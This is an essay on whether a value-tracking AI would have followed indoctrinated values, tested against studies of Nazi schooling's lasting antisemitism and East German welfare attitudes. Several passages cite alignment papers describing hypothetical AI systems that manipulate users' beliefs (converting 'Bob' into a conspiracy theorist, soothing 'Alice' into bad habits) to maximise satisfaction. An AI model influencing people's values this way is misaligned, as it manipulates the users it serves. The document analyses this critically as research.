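# Would a value-tracking AI have endorsed indoctrination? Lasting propaganda effects as a test

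## What a value-tracking AI is and what the test asks of it

Value alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. Most of its methods treat those values as fixed, although the values of both individuals and societies change over time. A value-tracking AI, or tracker, updates its goals as the values of the people it serves change. The alternative is anchoring, or fixing an AI's goals to the values people held at one chosen date.

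The choice matters most for a guardian AI, a hypothetical, very powerful AI that people have entrusted with protecting humanity and that can act on what it takes human values to be.

States, schools and mass movements have sometimes set out to change what people value, and some of the changes lasted. Surveys taken half a century after 1945 still found more antisemitism among Germans who had grown up under the Nazis than among those born earlier or later. A value-tracking AI in Nazi Germany would have had to follow that change, ignore it or oppose it, and working out which it would have done is a way to test the design. The economists and historians who measured such effects were not studying AI, so applying their findings to a guardian AI is a thought experiment, and its conclusions are inferences.

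### Anchoring and tracking

The main reason against anchoring is that every generation holds some views its descendants come to see as serious wrongs. A guardian AI anchored to prevailing opinion in Virginia in 1750 would still be treating enslaved people as property and protecting their owners' legal claims to them. There is no obvious reason to think opinion today is free of mistakes on that scale.

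Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put a milder version of this worry into mathematics. They modelled people who each have a personal AI assistant. A person's values drift towards whatever suits the current social environment. The assistant keeps a running average of the person's past values and, through its influence, pulls the person back towards that average. For one person in a steadily changing environment, the distance by which the person's values trail behind settles at

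lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

where v is the speed at which the environment moves, α the strength of the assistant's pull, λ the speed at which the assistant updates its picture of the person, and w the speed at which the person adapts. With the default settings of the simulations (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05) the formula puts the person 40 time steps behind the environment, against 20 with no pull at all. As λ approaches zero, which is the case closest to anchoring, the lag grows without limit.

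Within the model, faster updating mostly solves the problem of lag. But the model rests on the assumption that the environment shows which way values should move. In a dictatorship where people who adopt the official hatreds get on better than people who don't, the equation would stay the same, but the lag would measure how far the assistant is shielding its user from the regime. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model "does not distinguish between adaptive and harmful drift", and that a pull towards older values may protect people when, for example, human rights protections are eroding.

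An AI that tracks people's values will drop today's errors when people do, but for the same reason it will also adopt their future errors, including any that somebody has planted on purpose.

More mathematics will not separate good changes in a person's values from bad ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and points out that a different story with the same formal structure can make the same influence look desirable. The formal structure leaves out how the change came about, and historical cases can supply that information.

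Anchoring an AI to people's values at a fixed date doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody has to choose the date. Carroll and colleagues found that if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI fixes its goals, the AI's best policy is to keep him believing, and to pull him back if he recovers. An AI anchored to German opinion in 1938 would presumably do the same to a whole country. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on the limits of fixed values, makes the related argument that an AI needs a process that can revise both its values and the framework through which it understands them, and that "update faster" is not the remedy.

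### Parfit's question and Yudkowsky's proposal

Parfit (1984) had already raised this problem within a single life. In *Reasons and Persons*, he asked whether people have any reason to fulfil desires they used to have. He imagined working for fifty years to save Venice, wanting the city saved even if he later stopped caring, and then losing interest because of a new passion. He asked whether he would still have a reason to send money. He thought it plausible that a person may ignore a desire lost through a change of mind, since the desire rested on a value judgement that the person now rejects. He made an exception for the minority of cases in which people regard the change as a corruption. He also did not think that people are generally more likely to grow wiser with time than less wise.

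That exception is hard for a value-tracking AI to handle because it has to distinguish a change of mind from a corruption of values, and the people who have changed may be the least able to help.

In another of Parfit's cases, a young Russian of the nineteenth century is due to inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his socialist ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks, and in middle age he does ask. A person of sound mind can ordinarily release others from promises made to him, but she may plausibly believe that she made this one to the young man she married, whom her present husband has in a sense replaced. She has a great advantage over any value-tracking AI because her husband foresaw the change and told her in advance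 to count it as a corruption, while populations exposed to propaganda have rarely left such instructions.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should follow the wishes people would have under better conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not get him what he wants. For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be and had matured further together, and it would act where those wishes agree.

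Another of Fred's wishes, to kill Steve, bears more directly on indoctrination. Fred says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would therefore not count the killing as something Fred really wants. By the same reasoning, an AI could discount hatred that rests on false beliefs or conflicts with ideals the person still holds. Teaching that has changed the ideals themselves looks harder to undo. If Fred had learned at school that he had a duty to hate Steve's people, he would wish to be better at hating them. The proposal lets the AI judge that some of the ways ideas spread are not worth projecting forward, but the dispute is about which ones those are.

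### Preferences, attitudes, values, and the ways of changing them

A preference is a ranking of options, such as one job over another. An attitude is a settled evaluation of a particular thing, such as a political party or a minority, and most opinion surveys measure attitudes. A value is a broad standard, such as security or fairness, that people use to judge many things. People build their preferences from reasons and values, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), so a list of someone's preferences is a poor record of their reasons and values. In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values, and review evidence that all four change over time.

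The difference between values and attitudes affects what a survey can prove. Suppose someone gives a hostile answer about a minority. His school may have changed his values by teaching him that the group's members have less worth. Or it may have taught him a lie about what they had done, so that his old values produced a new attitude. An AI that tracks attitudes would absorb the prejudice in both cases, while one that tracks values might reject it in the second. A third possibility is preference falsification, which means stating in public a view one does not hold in private. Under a dictatorship, he may give the hostile answer only because it is safer.

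Deliberately shaping people's values is not suspect in itself. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea that moral education should train desire back to Aristotle, and they include anti-smoking campaigns among the kinds of influence that institutions treat as legitimate. This report distinguishes education from propaganda and indoctrination. Education, at its best, shapes people while leaving them able to encounter rival views and revise what they learned. Propaganda is organised communication meant to move opinion towards its sponsor's ends, whether or not anyone believes it. Indoctrination is sustained teaching meant to fix beliefs or values while shutting out rival views and evidence. A lesson on the wrongs of slavery aims to shape children's values, but it is still education as long as they are free to read opposing views and argue against it. Real school systems mix all three, so any usable criterion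 must allow for degrees.

### The steps of the test

1. Take a durable shift: a change in attitudes that researchers could still measure years after the campaign that produced it had ended.
2. Check its cause and how long it lasted. Researchers often compare an exposed cohort, meaning people born in the years that put them under the programme when young, with people born earlier or later. Without some such comparison, war, poverty or simple ageing might explain the difference.
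3. Fix a tracking rule, which specifies whose preferences the AI follows, when it measures them and how it combines them. "Follow what people want" is not yet a rule. It leaves open whether exiles, prisoners and children count, and whether the AI consults people in public or in private.
4. Work out what an AI with that rule would have done before the programme began, while it ran and after it ended.
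5. Judge the result. Should the AI have followed the change, and did it?

Evidence can establish the size of the shift and possibly its cause. We have to deduce what the AI would have done, and that deduction depends on assumptions about what it could have observed. Whether it would have acted well is a moral judgement.

### What "would have endorsed" can mean

Carroll and colleagues open with a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging good habits. She ends up eating badly but feeling content, and she approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

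If someone claims that the assistant "endorsed" the change in Alice, the claim could mean any of the following:

- **Approval afterwards:** the AI accepts the new values as its guide once people hold them.
- **Approval beforehand:** the AI, consulted before the programme starts, judges it a good thing.
- **Participation:** the AI helps to carry the programme out.

A rule can pass on one of these and fail on another. For example, if most people oppose a plan to indoctrinate their children, an AI that does whatever most people want at the time will disapprove of the plan. If the plan goes ahead anyway, most people will hold the new values twenty or thirty years later, and the AI will act on them.

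An AI that maximises people's satisfaction over time, as they feel it at each moment, can have an incentive to change their beliefs. In Bob's case, the first exposure to conspiracy material scores −100 because he dislikes it, and each later exposure scores +100 because by then he is a believer. Over three or more steps, the AI does best by converting him, even though he would have refused the change beforehand.

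Anchored AIs can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the population at the chosen date valued obedience to the government above most things. The AI might then help a ministry run its new schools but later decline to adopt the values those schools had produced. It would pass the test on later approval but fail it on participation, and its participation caused the harm.

### Two kinds of error

A tracker makes a false acceptance when it follows a change in values that indoctrination produced. It makes a false rejection when it blocks or ignores a change it should have followed. A guardian AI would have made the second error by resisting the abolition of slavery.

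A test with only evil cases would detect only false acceptance. If it consisted of ten episodes of indoctrination, an AI that never updates would score ten out of ten, even with no ability to recognise indoctrination. If the test also included ten episodes in which people changed their values for good reasons, such as the spread of religious toleration or of votes for women, that AI would score ten out of twenty, and so would an AI that follows every change.

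A count of errors doesn't show which kind is worse. False acceptance could put a guardian AI's power behind a persecution, and false rejection could keep an old injustice in place, perhaps permanently if the AI is strong enough. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to require less agreement among people to prevent something than to steer humanity towards one particular future. This rule works quite well for deciding whether to participate, since an AI could decline to help with a suspect programme on fairly weak evidence. It is less helpful for deciding whether to block a reform, because blocking is also prevention, and people who suffer under the old arrangement would keep suffering during the delay.

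### The hindsight objection

One objection to this test is that passing it proves nothing, because everyone who runs it already knows how Nazi Germany ended. With that knowledge, it is easy to write a rule that gives the right answer, such as "follow public opinion except where it turns antisemitic." That rule would be useless against the next propaganda campaign, which will have other targets.

The reply is to require the rule's author to state it using only what somebody could have known at the time, without naming the movements that turned out badly or citing their consequences. For example, a rule applied to 1936 may mention that the government had closed newspapers, rewritten textbooks and jailed its opponents, but not the death camps, which an observer could not have known about then. A further safeguard is to settle the wording on one historical case and then apply it unchanged to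 others, including some in which values changed for the better.

Hindsight still affects the final judgement, in which people living now decide which changes the AI should have followed. Their own values may be partly the result of indoctrination that nobody has noticed. Parfit was torn over the same doubt about individuals. He thought it seems arrogant to assume that one's own values happen to be the best justified, but that it may be absurd to claim that one must not value more what one values more. The doubt matters little when a programme prepared the way for mass murder, but much more when people still disagree about whether the change was progress. A test made up of such disputed cases would mostly measure the views of whoever marked it.

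## Nazi schooling and the prejudice it left behind

Nazi Germany makes a good first case because hardly anyone disputes how to judge what the regime taught, and because researchers have measured the lasting effect unusually well. The regime held power only from 1933 to 1945, so some Germans spent nearly all their schooldays under it, while others a decade or so older or younger spent almost none. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses that difference to test whether Nazi teaching still affected attitudes to Jews in 1996 and 2006.

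### What the regime taught children

Racial ideology ran through the whole school curriculum, from biology to arithmetic. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015), a summary of their study for general readers, quotes an exercise that called Jews "aliens in Germany". It gave the population in 1933 as 66,060,000, of whom 499,682 were Jews, and pupils had to work out the percentage of aliens, about 0.76%. To get the answer, a child had to accept, at least while doing the sum, that German Jews were foreigners.

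Outside school, young people had to join the Hitler Youth. Racial ideology filled 45 of the 105 pages in the official handbook for training its members, but the organisation also offered activities that children enjoyed. Merritt and Merritt (1970), in *Public Opinion in Occupied Germany*, summarise the surveys that the American occupation authorities carried out between 1945 and 1949. In December 1947, interviewers spoke to members of post-war youth clubs who had earlier been in the Hitler Youth. These former members had most liked its social activities (36%), followed by sport and games (32%), and had most disliked its militarism (43%).

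Films, radio, books and newspapers carried the same message to children and adults. School and the Hitler Youth reached children everywhere, but radio sets and cinemas were more common in some towns than in others, so researchers can check whether the media had a separate effect.

### Asking about Jews fifty years later

The evidence comes from the German General Social Survey (ALLBUS), which included seven questions about Jews in 1996 and 2006. Voigtländer and Voth kept only respondents whose parents and grandparents were German, which left about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities.

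Interviewers asked whether Jews had too much influence in the world, whether they were partly responsible for their own persecution, whether they exploited their status as victims, and whether they should have equal rights. They also asked whether respondents felt ashamed of German crimes against Jews, and how they would feel about a Jewish neighbour or a Jew marrying into the family. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 7, which Voigtländer and Voth arranged so that 7 was always the most hostile answer.

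The share of hostile answers, meaning 5 or above, varied widely by question. About 17% of respondents blamed Jews for their own persecution and 21.5% opposed equal rights, while almost 46% thought that Jews exploited their status as victims. Because one question alone would give a misleading picture, Voigtländer and Voth built two measures.

The first measure is the average of all seven answers. The second counts "committed" antisemites, who answered 6 or 7 on each of the three questions about influence, responsibility for persecution, and exploiting victim status. ALLBUS asked these three questions only about Jews. It also asked the other four about Turks and other foreigners, so hostile answers to those might express a dislike of outsiders in general. About 4% of the whole sample met this strict threshold for committed antisemitism.

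All seven questions measure attitudes rather than values, so the answers cannot show whether a respondent thought Jews had less worth or only believed lies about them. The survey also cannot detect respondents who hid their hostility from the interviewer.

### Comparing people by year of birth

If prejudice had simply faded from one generation to the next, committed antisemites would be steadily less common in each later decade of birth, with people born in the 1930s falling between those born in the 1920s and those born in the 1940s. If Nazi teaching had a lasting effect of its own, committed antisemites should be more common than this trend predicts among people born in the decades whose children received it.

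The graph does slope downwards, but it has a bump at the 1930s. About 10% of people born in that decade were committed antisemites, more than double the share among those born in the decade before or after, and almost three times the share among those born after 1950.

People born in different decades also differ in ways unrelated to Nazi lessons, such as how long they stayed at school. Voigtländer and Voth therefore used regression, a statistical method that estimates the gap between two groups while holding other recorded differences constant. They adjusted for sex, education, residence in the former Soviet zone, the respondent's view of the economy, town size, the town's share of foreigners and survey year.

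After those adjustments, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else, among whom the share was 3.6%. That makes them roughly two and a half times as likely. The margin of error runs from about 3.5 to 8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Their average score on the seven questions was also 0.35 points higher than everyone else's average of 3.15.

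The size of the gap depends on who is in the comparison:

| Group compared | Extra committed antisemites | Difference in average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1930–39, against everyone else | 5.8 points | 0.35 |
| Born 1930–39, against others born before 1950 | 3.9 points | 0.20 |
| Born 1920–39, against everyone else | 4.4 points | 0.37 |

The middle row is probably the fairest test because it leaves out Germans born after 1950, who are less prejudiced for many reasons and make the 1930s cohort look worse by contrast. Without them, about two-thirds of the gap remains.

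These figures show a large effect on a minority. Nine in ten people born in the 1930s were not committed antisemites by this definition, and the cohort's average score of about 3.5 was still on the tolerant side of the midpoint. The difference of 0.35 is about three-tenths of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread around the average. However, people gave these answers more than fifty years after the lessons stopped, so the answers measure the prejudice that remained, which may be much less than the children had absorbed by 1945. The distinction matters because a value-tracking AI would have been reading people's attitudes at the time as well as half a century later.

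### Other reasons for the gap

Age is the most obvious rival explanation. People born in the 1930s were roughly 56 to 66 in 1996, and perhaps Germans become more prejudiced as they near retirement. A survey taken in a single year cannot separate the effect of age from that of belonging to a generation, because people born in the same year are also about the same age when surveyed.

If age explained the hostility, people born before 1920, who were older still, should have been at least as hostile, but they weren't. The comparison is imperfect, because few of them lived long enough to take part and the survivors may not be typical.

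The occupation surveys provide better evidence. In April 1948 the Americans surveyed people aged 15 and over in their zone and found the most antisemitism among those aged 15 to 19, who were born between about 1928 and 1933. Age alone could explain both results only if it made teenagers the most prejudiced Germans in 1948 and people in their sixties the most prejudiced in 1996. A simpler explanation is that largely the same generation stood out both times. The two studies used different questions, so we can't use them to measure how much of the prejudice faded in between.

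That generation also lived through bombing, hunger, the loss of fathers and, for millions, flight from the east, but the occupation surveys give little support to the idea that hardship left them resentful and ready to blame somebody. In December 1946, the most intensely antisemitic respondents reported no more trouble with everyday difficulties than the least prejudiced did. In April 1948, Germans expelled from eastern Europe were no more prejudiced than the people they settled among. These surveys covered the general population, so they don't rule out a special effect on children. But Germans born in the early 1940s also grew up with hunger and ruined cities, and the 1940s cohort shows no such bump in prejudice.

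Germans born in the 1920s were at most 13 when Hitler took power, and many spent their teenage years in the Hitler Youth, so they ought to be at least as prejudiced as those born in the 1930s. Both men and women in this cohort did score higher than other Germans on the average of the seven questions. The women also included significantly more committed antisemites, but the men did not.

Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the extremists among the men born in the 1920s had died. Many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS, which suffered very heavy casualties. If so, towns with a record of antisemitic activity should have lost more of their young men. Voigtländer and Voth identified such towns by attacks on synagogues, deportations, pogroms and antisemitic letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*, and found that fewer men born in the 1920s had survived there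 to enter the sample. They proposed the explanation after seeing the result, which is a reason for some caution, but the women's answers support it because women did not fight in those divisions. If the explanation is right, the figures for those born in the 1920s understate the effect of the teaching.

The youngest children had barely started school when the war ended; someone born in 1939 was six. Voigtländer and Voth cite psychological studies from several countries in which preschool children already favoured their own group and disliked others. They also cite the memoirs of Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth and recalled absorbing nationalist teaching at five and six as naturally as his morning milk.

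This makes an effect on very young children possible but does not establish one. The main results group ten years of births together. A child born in 1930 could have spent nine years in Nazi schools, and children like that may account for most of the gap. The youngest may have learned their prejudice mostly from parents and older siblings.

### What Germans told the occupiers

Interviewers for the occupation surveys also repeatedly asked Germans in the American zone whether National Socialism had been a bad idea or a good idea badly carried out. In eleven surveys between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47% chose "good idea badly carried out" and 41% chose "bad idea". In 1947 the average for "good idea" was 52%, even though the Allies had been trying to re-educate the country for two years.

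The figure varied considerably, falling to 42% in July 1946 and reaching 55% in August 1947, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism (1945–47)*, an online copy of one of the survey summaries from OMGUS, the American military government. In August 1947, 68% of people under 30 called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out, almost the same share as among former Nazi party members (67%).

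These numbers don't belong with the evidence on antisemitism, because the question does not measure it. In December 1946 the Americans used eight questions on attitudes to Jews to sort about 3,000 people in their zone into five groups. They classed 20% as having little bias, 19% as nationalists, 22% as racists, 21% as antisemites and 18% as intense antisemites. Only 51% of the people with little bias said that National Socialism had been a bad idea, compared with 27% of the intense antisemites.

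So about half of the least prejudiced Germans declined to call Nazism a bad idea. Some may have been thinking of jobs or public order when they heard the word "idea". In July 1947, people who tended to excuse National Socialism preferred economic security to liberty by 70% to 22%, but roughly six in ten of all respondents in that period also chose security. Answers to the "bad idea" question reflect nostalgia, hardship and ideology in unknown proportions.

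Nobody had asked comparable questions before 1933, so we also cannot tell from the surveys how much of this sympathy the regime had created. Merritt and Merritt make this point about several of the results. They describe an attempt to get around the problem, in which interviewers put the same claim to two halves of a sample but attributed it to Hitler in only one half. One claim was that areas with large German minorities should join Germany. When it was presented as a claim that often circulated before the war, 36% said they had agreed with it, compared with 39% when it was presented as something Hitler had often said. On the claim that only "international Jewry" would profit from a war, the figures were 14% without Hitler's name and 11% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Merritt and Merritt took this as a sign that Hitler may have drawn on views people already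 held, while strengthening them.

Young Germans also had not absorbed every part of Nazi ideology equally. In December 1947, interviewers asked how a new youth club should get its leader. Among those aged 13 to 25, 57% wanted a majority vote rather than an appointment, compared with 54% of adults. This is a weak test of belief in democracy, but these young people had been brought up on the principle that leaders command and followers obey, and they answered much as their elders did. They differed more clearly from their elders in their prejudice against Jews.

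### Where older prejudice made the teaching more effective

The effect of Nazi teaching varied with how antisemitic a place had been before the First World War. In the 1890s, parties that campaigned almost entirely against Jews began to compete in German national elections. They never won a large share of the national vote, but in some districts they took more than 40%. To measure this earlier antisemitism, Voigtländer and Voth used the parties' average vote share in six elections between 1890 and 1912.

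Among respondents of all ages, just over 2% were committed antisemites in the third of places where those parties had been weakest, and nearly 8% in the third where they had been strongest. The more telling result concerns the people who grew up under the regime. With the adjustments for individual and local differences, the extra share of committed antisemites among people born in the 1930s comes to

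extra share = 4.3 points + 0.399 × (antisemitic vote in 1890–1912, in per cent)

The cohort effect is 4.3 points where the antisemitic parties had won no votes and about 8.3 points (4.3 + 4.0) where they had averaged 10%. A fairly modest difference in voting before 1914 therefore goes with nearly twice the effect on children who started school a generation later. For people born in other decades, the same 10 points of antisemitic vote add only about 0.4 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

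The first number in the equation is as important as the second, because Nazi teaching seems to have worked even where antisemitic parties had earlier won no votes. In some of those places no antisemitic party had put up a candidate, so the vote may have missed some hostility. But Voigtländer and Voth got very similar results when they left those places out.

They attribute the amplification to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to claims that fit existing beliefs. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, similarly advised that propaganda works only when it broadly agrees with what its audience already thinks. But six-year-olds have few political beliefs to confirm, so the adults around them may matter more. Heck wrote that children born into Nazism had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to resist and pass on their opposition, and that few were. In towns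 with little history of antisemitic voting, a child was more likely to meet an adult who disagreed with the teacher. Voting records cannot show which of these processes was at work.

### Kelly's criticism of comparisons between places

The economist Morgan Kelly has heavily criticised claims that connect a place's distant past with its present. Kelly explained in *The standard errors of persistence* (2019) that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, which can make two unrelated things look connected. If some historical event was common in the south and rare in the north, almost anything else that varies from south to north today, such as income or church attendance, will appear to follow from it. The resemblance between neighbours also means that a sample of 264 towns contains far fewer than 264 independent pieces of evidence.

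Conley and Kelly (2024), in a longer paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated the problem with artificial data. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each town two independently generated random values, both of which tended to be similar in nearby towns. Standard methods should find a significant connection between the two values in about 5% of trials, but they found one in 38%. Conley and Kelly then re-examined 30 published studies of historical persistence, using a method that accounts for similarity between neighbours, and the results of only two remained significant at the 5% level.

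One of the 30 was an earlier paper by Voigtländer and Voth, on whether towns that attacked their Jewish residents in the Middle Ages were more antisemitic under the Nazis. Its result weakened, with the probability of it arising by chance increasing from 1.2% to about 7%. Conley and Kelly insist they did not set out to disprove individual studies, and that failing to detect an effect is different from showing there is none. They did not test the 2015 study of Nazi schooling.

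The criticism applies to only part of that study. The cohort effect, the gap between people born in the 1930s and everyone else, does not depend on comparing places, because every town has residents of all ages. It is also about five times its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The amplification effect, the connection with votes before 1914, is more vulnerable to the criticism. Voigtländer and Voth allowed for similarity between people in the same town, but Conley and Kelly warn that adjusting within many small areas is unreliable when neighbouring areas resemble each other. The amplification effect is about two and a half times its standard error. In the simulation with imaginary towns, 21% of the trials produced a false connection more than three times its standard error. The German data may be less prone to false connections than the simulated data, but until someone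 checks, the cohort effect deserves more confidence than the amplification effect.

The results also need care because ALLBUS recorded where people lived when interviewed, which for many of them was not where they went to school. Such migration would usually blur a real pattern rather than create a false one. The sample also averages about 20 people per town, so if 4% of Germans are committed antisemites, more than 40% of towns would have none in the sample by chance. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about any particular town than about groups of towns.

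Regional rankings of prejudice can also change. In December 1946, Bavaria had a smaller share of racists and antisemites than the other two states in the American zone. In 1996 and 2006, Lower Bavaria, one of its districts, had the highest opposition to equal rights for Jews in the country, at 48%. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys asked different questions and Lower Bavaria is only part of the state.

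### School, radio and cinema

If Nazi media had driven the effect, children in towns with more radios and cinemas should have grown up more prejudiced. Voigtländer and Voth collected local data on radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members per head. None of the three predicted how much more antisemitic the exposed cohorts were. The estimates were close to zero with narrow margins of error, so a large local effect is unlikely.

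Voigtländer and Voth concluded by elimination that schools and youth organisations were probably the main cause of the lasting prejudice. Nazi schooling was the same everywhere, so there are no German towns without it to use as a comparison. Radio may also have influenced every town about equally once enough households had a set, in which case comparing towns by their number of sets would miss its effect. The evidence fits schooling best, but it does not directly measure what happened in classrooms.

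Time in school did not in itself make people prejudiced. In December 1946, 63% of people with seven years of education fell into the three most biased groups, compared with 48% of those with twelve years or more. Most of these adults had finished school before 1933. The content of the lessons seems to have mattered more than the number of years in school.

These results also help with an older disagreement about Nazi propaganda. Many historians have held that propaganda and schooling helped make the regime's crimes possible, but Voigtländer and Voth acknowledge that studies of indoctrination have usually found few systematic effects, and cite Kershaw's *How Effective Was Nazi Propaganda?* (1983) as an example. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate propaganda for the general public from the education of children. Adults who heard a speech on the radio had other memories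 to compare it with, while a child who started school in 1936 heard the same claims from teachers and youth leaders for years and could remember no other Germany. Scepticism about the power of Nazi broadcasting fits quite well with the lack of an effect from radio and cinema, and does not count against a strong effect of schools.

### People born after the war

The prejudice seems to have spread beyond the children the regime taught. In towns where an especially large share of people born in the 1930s were committed antisemites, people born after 1945, 1955, 1965 and even 1975 were also more antisemitic. Voigtländer and Voth, who call this an "echo effect", still found it after accounting for how each place had voted before 1914, so a long local tradition of prejudice does not fully explain it.

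Families likely passed on some of this prejudice. In an earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) reported evidence that antisemitic attitudes pass from parents to children. The occupation surveys also offer weak evidence of this, since parents were more often prejudiced than childless couples in April 1948.

The echo is the least certain of these findings because it compares places, which leaves it open to Kelly's objection. Something else about those towns that the pre-1914 vote does not capture might have made both generations more hostile. If the echo is real, comparing people by year of birth understates the damage, because it counts people born after 1945 as unexposed even though some of them learned the prejudice second-hand. The youngest Germans born in the 1930s are now in their late eighties, so any effect that outlives them will have to be passed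 on by people who never had a Nazi teacher.

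## Communist rule, school textbooks and mass movements

Nazi Germany is a single, extreme case, so it can't show how deliberate attempts to change people's attitudes usually turn out. Economists and political scientists have measured the after-effects of several other attempts, including four decades of communist rule in East Germany, a change of school textbooks in China, and a racist film that toured the United States from 1915. Some attitudes lasted for decades after the government that had encouraged them was gone, others hardly changed, and one attempt to weaken an identity seems to have strengthened it.

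### East Germans and the welfare state

After World War II, the Soviet Union occupied eastern Germany. In 1949 this zone became the German Democratic Republic (GDR), a communist state with a planned economy, while the western zones became a capitalist democracy. When the two reunited in 1990, researchers could compare people who had shared a country until 1945 and then lived under opposite systems.

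In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) made that comparison using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households over many years. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old, and people who need care. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". They counted anyone who chose "only the state" or "mostly the state" as favouring state provision, and anyone who had lived in the GDR before reunification as East German, wherever they lived when surveyed.

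In 1997, after adjustments for age, income, education, work and family, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to favour state provision, with the gap varying by the group in need. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by roughly 4 to 6.5 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to close.

Interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, 27 years after reunification, and by then the gap between East and West was narrowing more slowly. Since 2002, it had shrunk significantly only on support for the unemployed. At the pace of those fifteen years, East and West would agree about the unemployed by 2025, but would need another 98 years to agree about the sick and another 208 to agree about people who need care. Two surveys are too few for a reliable forecast that far ahead, but the estimate that convergence would take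 one to two generations now looks optimistic.

Few individuals changed their minds in that period. Between 2002 and 2017 the East-West gap on support for the unemployed fell by 6.8 points in the whole sample, but by only 0.5 points among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years. Most of the narrowing occurred because older East Germans left the survey and younger ones, whose views were closer to those in the West, made up more of it. West Germans had also become more favourable to state provision, so the East was not simply moving towards the opinions the West had held in 1990. A value-tracking AI that looked only at averages could mistake this generational replacement for people changing their minds.

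People born in the 1990s never lived in a divided Germany, but their parents' history still seems to influence their views. Among about 870 of them, those with at least one parent from the GDR favoured state provision more on all five questions, although the difference was clear only on provision for families and, less firmly, for the old. Being born in the eastern states made no measurable difference once researchers took the parents' origin into account. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but this suggests that the attitude passed through families more than through neighbourhoods or schools, as antisemitism may have done after the Nazi period.

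### Living under a system and being indoctrinated by it

The GDR taught its citizens communist doctrine, but it also gave them secure incomes, restricted private business and left them few ways to invest. A woman from Leipzig may want the state to pay for old-age care because her teachers persuaded her that socialism was just. She may also want it because the state had always paid, because she couldn't build up savings, or because she lost her job in 1991. Only the first reason could come from indoctrination, and the survey question can't distinguish it from the others, which are ordinary responses to experience and circumstances.

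Some evidence suggests that East Germans' views on state provision owed much to their experience of the GDR. In 2018 the panel's interviewers asked East Germans about their lives there. Researchers classed about 20% as supporters of the regime, because they had belonged to the ruling party or worked in sensitive public jobs, and 22% as opponents, because they had joined the demonstrations or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. In 1997, even the opponents had been significantly more favourable to state provision than West Germans for four of the five groups in need. The supporters tended to differ more from West Germans, and they took longer to move towards Western opinion.

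People who marched against the government had presumably not accepted everything it taught them, yet most seem to have kept expecting the state to look after the vulnerable. A weakness of the classification is that it relies on what people said about themselves almost thirty years later, when it was more respectable to have been an opponent than a party member.

Economic hardship after reunification also contributed. When researchers control for unemployment in each state, the estimated effect of having lived in the East falls by roughly a quarter to a third. The panel survey first included these questions seven years after reunification, when many East Germans had already been through mass privatisation and job losses, so the surveys cannot fully separate the effects of communism from those of its collapse.

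Propaganda may have had a more distinct effect on how East Germans invest. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) reviews evidence that East Germans still invest less in shares than West Germans, and that those who do are more likely to hold shares in companies from China, Russia and Vietnam. This preference is hard to explain by saving habits, but it fits what the GDR taught about its friends and enemies. The same research found that East Germans who had suffered heavy pollution or religious repression are more willing than others to buy shares, so bad experiences could push people away from the official view.

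### Differences older than the border

A proper experiment needs two groups that start out alike, but Becker and colleagues argue that East and West Germans differed before the country was divided. The wartime Allies drew the border between their zones along the existing boundaries of German states and Prussian provinces, so it separated regions that already had different economies, religions and politics.

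In 1925 blue-collar workers made up 35.6% of the labour force in the counties that later became West Germany and about 47% in those that became East Germany. In the national election of December 1924 the Communist Party won 5.0% of the vote in the future West and almost twice as much in the future East. Left-wing parties together won 25.4% in the future West and 40.6% in the future East. Comparing only places close to the border doesn't remove these differences, because the share of blue-collar workers differed by 7.3 points even among the 59 counties that touched the border.

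Emigration then widened the political difference. About a fifth of East Germany's population left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. They were better educated and more likely to be self-employed than the West Germans they joined. In surveys decades later, they also wanted a smaller role for the state than people who had always lived in the West. Their departure made the East more favourable to state provision and the West less so, without anyone having to change their opinion.

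Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had an answer to part of this criticism. In their data the gap was largest among older people, who had spent longest under communism, and a regional tradition of voting for the left would not obviously produce that pattern. But emigration might, because many people in the older generations who disliked communism left before the Wall went up, while the youngest generation, born later, lost hardly any such people.

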